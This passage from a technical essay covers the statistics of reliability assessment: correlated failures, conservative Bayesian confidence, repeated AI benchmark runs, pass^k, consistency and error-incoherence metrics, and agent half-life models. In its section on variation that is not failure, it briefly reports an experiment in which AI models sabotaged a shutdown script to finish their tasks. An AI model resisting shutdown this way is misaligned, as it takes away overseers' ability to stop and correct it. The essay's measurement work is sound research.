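(1 − *x*) · (1 − (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

With λ = *x* this reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ, the expression behind the zero-failure formula.

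Suppose a system fails on one demand in a thousand and faces 3,000 tests. It passes them all about 5% of the time if the tests are independent, and about 74% of the time if λ is 0.9.

| λ | Average length of a burst | Chance of passing 3,000 tests | Clean tests for 95% confidence that pfd ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 5,983 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74% | 29,917 |
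| 0.99 | 100 | 97% | 299,174 |

When λ is 0.9, failures arrive in bursts of ten on average. The overall failure rate is still one in a thousand, so there are only a tenth as many bursts as there would be separate failures if failures were independent. A test run with no failures is therefore more likely, and the same assurance takes about ten times as many tests. As λ approaches 1, the system tends either to succeed throughout the test or to fail throughout it, so it passes with a probability of 99.9% however many tests there are.

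Negative correlation has little effect by comparison. A system that never fails twice in a row would pass the 3,000 tests 4.96% of the time, compared with 4.97% for independent tests, because failures this rare seldom occur in consecutive tests anyway.

Even these figures may make a faulty program look more reliable than it is. In the Klotz model, the chance of a long run of successes still falls exponentially with its length, but with Bishop's wandering inputs it fell more slowly.

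### Repeated runs of the same tasks

AI developers often run a model several times on each task in a benchmark, and these repeated runs can also fail together. A model run ten times on each of 100 tasks might have an observed success rate of 90%. If all 1,000 outcomes were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one) would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the model instead fails every time on the same ten tasks, the repeats don't make the estimate more precise, and the standard error is that of only 100 tests, √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points.

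Most models fall somewhere between. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two runs of the same task. It is 0 when the task makes no difference to the chance of success and 1 when every run of a task ends the same way. For *N* runs of each task, the number of independent tests that each task is worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for two OpenAI models with web search on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use. They ran each question 64 times. The values ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. The table applies these values to the example of 100 tasks.

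| ρ | What 100 tasks run ten times each are worth | Standard error at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 tests | 0.95 points |
| 0.30 | 270 tests | 1.8 points |
| 0.77 | 126 tests | 2.7 points |
| 1 | 100 tests | 3.0 points |

Spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks therefore gives a more precise estimate than repeating fewer tasks more often. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as differences between runs. With 400 runs in total, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each. But the same paper recommends a formula for confidence intervals that divides by the total number of runs, as if the runs were independent. By the paper's own breakdown of the variance, those intervals are too narrow whenever some tasks are harder than others.

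The larger standard error applies when the claim is about tasks in general and the 100 tasks are a sample of them. If the model will only be used on those 100 tasks, repeated runs are what the tester needs, because the only unknown is how often each task fails.

Repeated marking has the same weakness, because judgments of the same item are correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. On the half of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments of the same item (ρ) was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all their settings, a standard error that ignored the correlation was typically 2.7 times too small.

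Asking again does not solve this, because the effective number of judgments can never exceed 1/ρ. For the most correlated model in Zhang and Martinez's main comparison, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. They also tried a standard statistical method that treats repeated judgments as independent once the true answer is fixed. Its 95% intervals for how often a model accepted a wrong answer excluded the rate based on human labels in all 42 settings. If an AI judge overlooks some kind of mistake, asking the same judge ten times therefore helps little.

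### Conservative Bayesian inference

When a test record contains some failures, a tester can estimate ρ or λ from their pattern. But a record of three thousand successes and no failures looks the same whether λ is 0.001 or 0.99. The assessor's view of λ, and most of the conclusion, must therefore come from outside the record.

A Bayesian assessor would put this view into the prior, but few people can honestly state a complete prior, especially when it has to cover λ as well as the pfd. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence justifies, such as "I am 75% confident that the pfd is no more than one in 100,000". Of the infinitely many priors that fit that statement, the assessor uses the one that gives the claim the least support after the tests, and reports that level of support.

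An example from Salako and Zhao shows how it works. The assessor wants to claim a pfd of at most *b* = 1 in 10,000, the upper limit of SIL 4. Before testing, the assessor has a confidence θ of 75% that the developers have met a stricter goal, ε = 1 in 100,000. Assume for now that the tests are independent and that all *n* of them succeed. The worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly ε, because among the good systems that one is the least likely to pass. It puts the other 25% just above *b*, because among the bad systems that one is the most likely to pass. The lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's statement is then

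θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

After 10,000 clean tests this comes to 88%, and after 36,000 it is about 99%.

This caution can require many more tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough. The paper then keeps only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free tests. If the assessor can justify more and more detail about the prior, the required number approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

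The worst prior usually places all its weight on a few isolated values. Salako and Muhammad say that it does not represent the assessor's beliefs, which are in the partial statement. They also describe the conservatism as "relative, not absolute", since a different claim about the same system, or a different test record, has a different worst prior. They respond to the complaint that the method is too pessimistic by saying that it can only be as pessimistic as the assessor's limited evidence permits. If a result looks absurdly low, the evidence has not yet excluded some unfavourable possibility.

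### How successes can lower confidence

Now let the assessor admit a small doubt about independence, and write φ for the probability that the outcomes are positively correlated. The worst prior gives all of this probability to a system with a pfd just above *b* and λ equal to 1. Such a system passes any number of tests with probability 1 − *b*, or 99.99%. The lowest confidence becomes

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ + φ(1 − *b*)].

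The last term does not contain *n*, so testing cannot shrink it. The table below uses 5% for φ. Its final column replaces the stricter goal with a 75% belief that the system has no faults.

| Clean tests | Independence certain | 5% doubt about independence | 5% doubt, but system may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
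| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 1% | 94% |

In the third column, confidence rises to a peak of about 90% after some 36,000 tests and then falls almost to zero, even though no test fails. This is counterintuitive but correct. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests, so a clean record that long is unlikely even for a good system. The remaining explanation is that something makes success almost certain whatever the pfd is.

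Salako and Zhao give examples of how testing could miss failures. The test cases may be easier than those in real use, the procedure that generates them may systematically miss the failure region, or the judge may fail to notice failures. Engineers would look into all of these if a test bench produced a million perfect results for a product they believed to be only very good.

The rise and fall in confidence also occurs without the crude prior. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor supplies a complete, smooth prior for the pfd and is vague only about the correlation. Salako and Zhao tried three such priors, which gave the claim of one in 10,000 an initial probability of 60%, 63% and 83%, and set the doubt about positive correlation at 5%. Confidence rose and then fell in all three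 cases, though it stayed close to the figure for independent tests longest for the most confident assessor. They also proved that with priors of this kind, confidence always tends to zero eventually if the assessor gives positive correlation any probability above zero.

How far confidence can rise depends heavily on the probability the assessor gives to positive correlation. In the table's example, the lowest confidence can reach 99% only if that probability is below about 0.36%. Few people could defend a number that small without examining the test equipment closely.

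### Systems that may have no faults

The fall disappears if the system could be free of faults, as Littlewood suggested of the secondary shutdown system at Sizewell B. A fault-free system never fails, so an endless record without failures does not count against it.

Confidence still has a ceiling. As the tests accumulate, only two explanations survive: the system is fault-free, or it has a pfd just above *b* and the tests are perfectly correlated. Both predict success on nearly every run of tests, so further successes cannot tell them apart. Their relative weight stays where the assessor's prior beliefs put it, and confidence levels off at

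θ / (θ + (1 − *b*)φ).

With 75% belief in fault-freeness and 5% doubt about independence (φ), the ceiling on confidence is just under 94%. Salako and Zhao's example is a reactor protection system that the assessor is 70% confident has no faults. For that assessor to reach 99% confidence, φ would have to be no more than about 0.7%. If φ is 30%, so that tests are correlated whenever the system has faults, the ceiling is 70% and testing cannot raise the assessor's confidence.

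Past a certain point, checking the tests themselves is more useful than running more of them. After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor would learn more by planting known faults to see whether the judge catches them, or by checking that the system resets between demands, than by running another million.

### Isolated and consecutive failures

An isolated failure among many successes can help certify a high success rate because it rules out perfect positive correlation, under which a system either passes every test or fails every test. The worst prior then has to be based on a system with weaker clustering, and a long run of successes is evidence that the tested system is not of that kind.

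The effect can be large. Suppose the assessor from the table, who has 5% doubt about independence, is also certain that the pfd is at least one in a million. (Without some such lower limit, the worst prior could make every good system so nearly perfect that the failure would rule it out.) After 10,000 tests with one failure somewhere in the middle, the lowest confidence is only about 7%, compared with 85% if there were no failures. After 300,000 tests, it is about 99% with the failure and 43% without. An early failure sharply lowers confidence at first, but enough further successes raise it above the level it would have reached with no failures.

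Salako and Zhao found the same reversal in an example about driverless cars, which were claimed to cause no more than one fatal event in 100 million miles, about the rate of the average American driver. Doubt about independence eventually undermined confidence when there were no fatal events on record, but they report that confidence could climb towards certainty when there were a few, though each additional event greatly increased the mileage required. In the smaller example above, confidence recovers only temporarily. By a million tests, it has dropped back to 56% or less, because a system with a pfd of one in 100,000 should have failed about ten times by then, and it has failed once.

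Consecutive failures set back confidence more than the same number of isolated ones. Suppose two records of equal length each contain two failures, adjacent in the first record and far apart in the second. If tests are independent, the two records are equally probable. But for a system with a pfd of one in 10,000 and a λ of 0.9, the first record is about 900,000 times as probable as the second, because the adjacent failures need one burst to begin, while the separated ones need two, each ending after a single failure. After adjacent failures, the assessor therefore has renewed reason to suspect a bad system whose bursts are rare, and needs many more successes to overcome that suspicion. In Salako and Zhao's driving example, confidence recovered later when some of the failures were consecutive, although the total number of failures was the same.

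Some prior beliefs make it impossible to regain confidence after certain failures. Suppose an assessor thinks positive correlation is at least as probable as the system's having met its goal. Under the worst prior that fits this belief, every good system has perfectly correlated outcomes. An isolated failure rules out all such systems, so the lowest confidence drops to zero and stays there. The same happens after consecutive failures if the assessor thinks negative correlation is at least that probable, since under the worst prior good systems then never fail twice in a row. Salako and Zhao advise gathering stronger evidence first rather than starting a test that cannot succeed.

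### What the pessimism is for

The Klotz model is stationary, meaning that *x* and λ stay the same for the whole test, so it cannot represent a software update, a wearing part or a seasonal pattern such as bad weather on certain routes. It also assumes that each outcome depends only on the one immediately before it. It treats all failures as one kind, so it counts a harmless slip the same as a disaster and cannot represent a harmless failure building up towards a serious one.

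Salako and Zhao regard the Klotz model as the smallest step away from independence, not as a faithful description of any system. An assessor who distrusts it can use the same procedure with a more general model. Salako and Zhao recommend calculating confidence twice, once assuming independence and once including the assessor's doubts, and comparing the results. The lower figure is a check on the independence assumption, not a prediction that a system with a million past successes is about to fail.

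The two figures in the table are 88% and 85% after 10,000 tests, so assuming independence makes little difference and an assessor need not put much effort into defending it. After 100,000 tests they are over 99.9% and 85%. Nearly all of the extra assurance then depends on the tests being independent, so someone should be able to explain why they are. The explanation may be short for a shutdown system that engineers reset before every simulated demand, but it would be much harder to give for a fleet of cars that share software, roads and weather.

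This reply seems right as far as it goes, but the assessor must supply φ. The result depends strongly on that number, and neither of Salako and Zhao's papers offers a way to measure it. An assessor who chooses 5% because it sounds modest has already limited how confident they can be after any clean record. It is more informative to work backwards, as with the 0.36% above, and calculate how small the doubt would have to be for the claim to hold.

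## How scattered and consistent failures are measured in AI models and agents

Running an AI model several times on each task adds less precision than you might expect from the number of runs. But it lets researchers see whether the model keeps failing on the same tasks or fails on different ones each time, which they can't tell from single runs. Researchers score repeated runs in several ways, and the order in which two systems rank can depend on the method used.

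### Success on every attempt

*Pass^k* is the chance that a system succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the system succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the attempts are independent, pass^k is the mean of *p*ᵢᵏ. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds, which under the same assumption is the mean of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ.

The table shows pass^k for three agents that each average a 90% success rate. One always fails on the same tenth of tasks, one has a 10% chance of failing on each task, and one never fails on four-fifths of tasks but fails half the time on the rest.

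| Attempts (*k*) | Always fails on the same 10% | 10% chance on every task | 50% chance on a fifth of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 85% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 81% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | 80% |

As *k* grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails. The ranking reverses under pass@k, because with eight attempts the agent that fails at random succeeds at least once on almost every task, while the agent that always fails the same tasks still succeeds on only 90%.

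The three agents' chances of success differ only when the same task is repeated. For eight different tasks drawn at random from the same population, all three have the same 43% chance of completing them all. Pass^k therefore matters most where users keep making the same request, as in customer service.

Real agents fall between the extremes. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao (not the Zhao who worked with Salako) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When METR ran an agent repeatedly on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

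### The Princeton reliability metrics

To measure more than success and failure, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions and measure these with twelve metrics.

- *Consistency* has four metrics: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, whether they use the same kinds of action, whether they take those actions in the same order, and how much their costs vary.
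- *Robustness* has three, which compare accuracy before and after the researchers inject technical faults, change data formats or rephrase the instructions.
- *Predictability* also has three. Calibration is whether tasks on which the agent reports 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, discrimination is whether it reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures, and the Brier score combines the two.
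- *Safety* has two, the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule and the severity of the violations when it did.

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. (τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.)

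The formula for outcome consistency has changed since the first version. Princeton's *Methodology* originally divided the sample variance of a task's outcomes by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), where *p̂* is the observed success rate on that task, and subtracted the result from one. But when every outcome is a pass or a fail, the sample variance over *K* runs is always *K*/(*K* − 1) times *p̂*(1 − *p̂*). For five runs the ratio is 1.25 whenever the outcomes are mixed, so the score was −0.25, which the formula raised to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same zero as one that succeeded twice, so the metric measured only the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

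Four readers pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the latest results. The corrected score for a task is

(2*p̂* − 1)².

This score is 1 if all runs of a task agree, 0.36 if one run in five differs from the rest, and 0.04 if two in five do. Princeton then averages the score over tasks.

The new score still depends only on the success rate for each task, so it cannot show whether failures came in a burst or were spread over a month. It also depends on overall accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1, but one with 99% accuracy cannot score below 0.96. The predictable invoice program would score 1 and the unpredictable one about 0.96, a small difference for two programs that need very different safeguards. Pass^k with a large *k*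 separates them much better. Over 100 readings of each page, the predictable program still scores 99%, while the unpredictable one drops to 37%.

Scoring only five runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2, not 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. According to Princeton, the score is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate a wider population. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a certifier needs to know how the agent will perform in future runs.

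Outcome consistency in the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, which Princeton calls low. With five runs per task, a score of 0.55 means that two runs of the same task ended differently 28% of the time, and a score of 0.87 means they did so 8% of the time. Even so, most failures recur. The most accurate agent has an accuracy of 80.0% and an outcome consistency of 0.85, so two of its runs of the same task disagree about 9% of the time. They would disagree 32% of the time if it were equally likely to fail every task. Roughly three-quarters of its failures would therefore happen again on a rerun.

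Rabanser and colleagues mainly conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. In the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales are hard to compare, though, because an agent that always fails can still be perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it predicts that it will fail. The highest accuracy score covers 76% of the distance from the lowest score to a perfect one, and the highest reliability score covers 58%, so the difference is smaller than the raw figures suggest. Comparisons between successive models avoid this problem. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

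Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents usually coped with technical faults, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. Calibration improved in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Discrimination scores in the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the most accurate agent is one of two that score 0.54. Its failures mostly recur on the same tasks, so someone could predict them much better from records of past runs than from the agent's own confidence, which barely indicates where it will fail.

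The results come from only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each. Where the models allowed it, the researchers turned off random sampling, so the remaining variation came from causes such as rounding and server load. They note that turning it off may overstate how reliable agents are in ordinary use. While checking the software, they found three ways agents could reach GAIA's correct answers, including through copies of the benchmark online, and closed them off before producing the current results.

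### Error-incoherence

The researchers behind Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error comes from variation between runs.

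The measure is easiest to understand for a pass-or-fail test. Suppose a model passes with probability *p*, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The mean squared error is 1 − *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)², and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence on that test is therefore just *p*, the success rate. Over many tests it is

Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ (1 − *p*),

which is the chance that a failed test would pass on a rerun. The predictable invoice program scores 0 and the unpredictable one 0.99. Unlike outcome consistency, error-incoherence puts the two programs far apart, but it contains no information about how often they fail.

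Hägele and colleagues measured it on four kinds of task: graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being modified. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose weights anyone can download. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so some of the measured variance comes from changes to the prompt rather than from differences between identical runs.

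Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning in all of these settings. Questions that needed longer reasoning were also harder, which could have explained the result, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length and compared the two halves. On GPQA, the answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate but much more incoherent. Software repairs that took more actions showed the same pattern. Allowing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so long reasoning may be more a sign that the model is struggling than a cause of erratic answers.

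Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions for Qwen3 models, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models made smaller errors, but bias shrank faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

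### The dispute over larger models

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that this measure can give a very good model the worst possible score. They invented answers to a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' code. The last column below gives the scores using squared error, which Hägele and colleagues used as an alternative.

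| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence (main version) | Error-incoherence (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine on every question is fully incoherent by the main version, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. The main version uses a logarithmic error and forms the average answer by multiplying probabilities. If each answer is a single letter, the most common letter gets nearly all the weight in this average. When that letter is correct, bias disappears and the formula counts every mistake as variance. Error-incoherence on a question is then approximately

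(share of answers that differ from the most common one) / (share of answers that are wrong).

Using squared error lowers the scores in the bottom two rows, but a model that leans towards the correct answer still scores as more incoherent than one that answers at random. The contrast between the top two rows also remains. It follows from the definition, because a model that is usually right can only be wrong by giving a different answer from its usual one.

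This also affects comparisons between small and large models. Suppose a small model is tested repeatedly on 100 hard questions. It always gets 50 wrong and 30 right, and gets the other 20 right half the time. On the same questions, a larger model always gets 5 wrong and 85 right, and gets the other 10 right half the time.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 40% | 90% |
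| Chance that two runs disagree on whether they succeed | 10% | 5% |
| Error-incoherence (squared error) | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The larger model is less erratic, but its error-incoherence is three times as high because it has eliminated most of its consistent errors.

Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the original data. They took the hardest fifth of MMLU questions for three model families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, and applied four other measures: the entropy (spread) of the answers, how often two answers disagreed, how often an answer differed from the most common one, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA. But error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of the three families.

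Both results can be true. Larger models contradict themselves less, but a larger share of the mistakes they still make on hard questions would change on another run. The disagreement rate is the better measure of how erratic a model is, while error-incoherence is more useful for deciding what to do about failures, because it indicates how many a rerun might catch.

The objection is weaker against the finding about reasoning length. The longer and shorter answers to the same question were about equally accurate, and at equal accuracy, higher error-incoherence means more disagreement between runs, at least for pass-or-fail tests. Comparisons between questions also support the finding. Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, which by Graham and colleagues' argument should have lowered error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. The objection based on single-letter answers also applies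 less to the commercial models, since Hägele and colleagues' main multiple-choice results for them used probabilities for each option.

### Variation that is not failure

Graham and colleagues also argue that a perfectly coherent model may give varying answers when a question is ambiguous, because different runs can settle on different readings. They cite an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. Later researchers found that the behaviour largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. A coherent model's answers may also vary because it is indifferent between the options. GPT-4o chose between nationalities when researchers forced it to decide whose lives to save, but when other researchers added a neutral option, it chose that every time.

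To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that either were high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the answers into positions, no two of which a person could sincerely hold at once. They then calculated the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in position *j*, and converted it to an effective number of positions, *e*ᴴ. This number is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they divide equally between two positions.

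The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A model would get the same average if one of its 20 answers contradicted the other 19 on 30% of questions and all 20 were compatible on the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions.

These results do not establish low failure rates. By the zero-failure formula, 20 compatible answers give 95% confidence only that a contradictory answer would appear less than about 14% of the time. A dangerous answer with a 1% chance of appearing each time would be missing from 82% of 20-answer sets. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss rare variations and that a low score does not certify a model as coherent. Their method also measures contradiction rather than error, so a model that gave the same bad advice 20 times would get a perfect score.

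Models given extra training on narrow material contradicted themselves much more on the same test. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was when asked. This model also became worse at school mathematics, but most of the specially trained models kept GPT-4.1's score of about 94% on a mathematics test while contradicting themselves more than it did. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency, though the researchers tried this only on models trained with politically slanted economics answers. A company that adapts a certified model to its own data therefore cannot assume that the model still fails in the same pattern, even if its success rate on a standard test has not changed.

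### Averaging repeated answers

If failures vary from run to run, combining several answers should reduce them. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities over groups of *E* answers, with *E* up to 32, and compared the averages of different groups. Variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, as statistical theory predicts for independent answers, and bias did not change.

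If a model's mean squared error is 0.10, with 0.07 from variance and 0.03 from bias, averaging ten answers reduces the error to 0.037. Averaging more answers can't bring it below 0.03, because averaging doesn't remove bias. Averaging can therefore reduce error substantially only when error-incoherence is high.

Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging over repeated attempts is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. An agent that has deleted a database, for example, cannot try again from the same starting point. A designer could instead have the agent draft several plans and compare them before it acts, but this would catch only mistakes visible in the plans. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance too, but they tested only averaging.

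### Long tasks and the half-life of an agent

In long tasks, one uncorrected mistake can ruin everything that follows. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would need. Its success rate then decays with length like a radioactive substance. If *T*₅₀ is the length of task it completes half the time, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

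S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate. If *T*₅₀ is the task length that the agent completes half the time, the length it completes with probability *q* is *T*₅₀ · ln *q* / ln 0.5. For 99%, this is about 1/69 of *T*₅₀, so an agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

One explanation for such a pattern is that a task consists of many steps, all of which must succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake. Ord compared a model based on this explanation with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. It fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Given the 59-minute figure, Ord's model predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR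 found that the task length agents complete half the time (*T*₅₀) had been doubling every seven months. If that continued and Ord's model held, in about four years agents would complete tasks of today's *T*₅₀ length 99% of the time.

Ord called the evidence suggestive and asked for more careful statistical tests. Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate per minute, or *hazard*, to change as a task goes on. Its shape parameter κ is 1 if the hazard is constant and less than 1 if it falls. Zhao gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord responded by withdrawing the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

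The revision makes a large difference at high success rates. The table shows what each shape implies for an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time.

| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length completed 80% of the time | 19 minutes | 17 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Length completed 90% of the time | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Length completed 99% of the time | 52 seconds | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
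| Success rate on two-hour tasks | 25% | 27% | 35% |

An agent with a falling hazard rate does better on very long tasks than Ord's original model predicts, but worse on short ones. The factor of 69 therefore looks optimistic for anyone who needs 99% success.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce these curves even if the agent does not become steadier as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and half have one of four hours, with a constant hazard within each task. The agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks, whereas if all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would complete only 20% of two-hour tasks (45% squared). Its hazard appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proved that any curve of the type METR uses could come from such a mixture,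 unless it is steeper than a certain limit.

Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within every task and longer tasks are no harder per minute, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task once. In the example, both probabilities are 36%. By the same reasoning, the task length at which one run has a 50% chance of success should be four times the length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. On this reading, the hazard rises during a task, whereas the Weibull curves suggested that it falls.

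But this reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which the steps of a short task were also the opening steps of a longer one. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at 48. For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

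These were small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the agents METR tested. But the effect means that we cannot tell from METR's results whether agents make more mistakes as they proceed or whether long tasks are harder from the first step. A certifier who needs 99% success on tasks of a certain length should test at that length, because none of these curves can safely replace the 299 tests without a failure that such a claim requires.

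## Which average: the same record over different situations and people

Every success rate is an average over a set of cases, which can differ in many ways besides task length from the cases that matter to someone relying on the system. The rate can change when the cases do, as it did when new customers sent the predictable invoice program more handwriting.

Suppose a program reads doses off prescriptions. It gets every dose right except those in micrograms, which it always reads as milligrams. At a high-street pharmacy, 0.1% of doses are in micrograms, so the program succeeds on 99.9% of prescriptions. A children's hospital buys the program because of that figure, but 2% of the hospital's doses are in micrograms. The success rate there is 98%, and the failure rate is twenty times as high as at the pharmacy. In both places, the success rate is zero for patients whose doses are in micrograms.

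Only the operational profile *p*(*x*) has changed, not the failure chances *f*(*x*), and this gives the hospital a way to limit the risk before it has any results of its own. If no kind of demand is more than *M* times as common in the new setting as in the old one, no term *p*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) can grow more than *M*-fold, so

new pfd ≤ *M* × old pfd.

Here *M* is 20, and the hospital's failure rate reaches the limit because every failure falls on the kind of dose whose share grew most. The limit holds only if the pharmacy had every kind of demand that the hospital has, and if the kinds are defined narrowly enough that *f* is the same in both settings. If the pharmacy had kept separate results for each kind of dose, the hospital could have calculated the rate for its own mix, which it can't do from a single overall percentage.

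### Three million branch accounts

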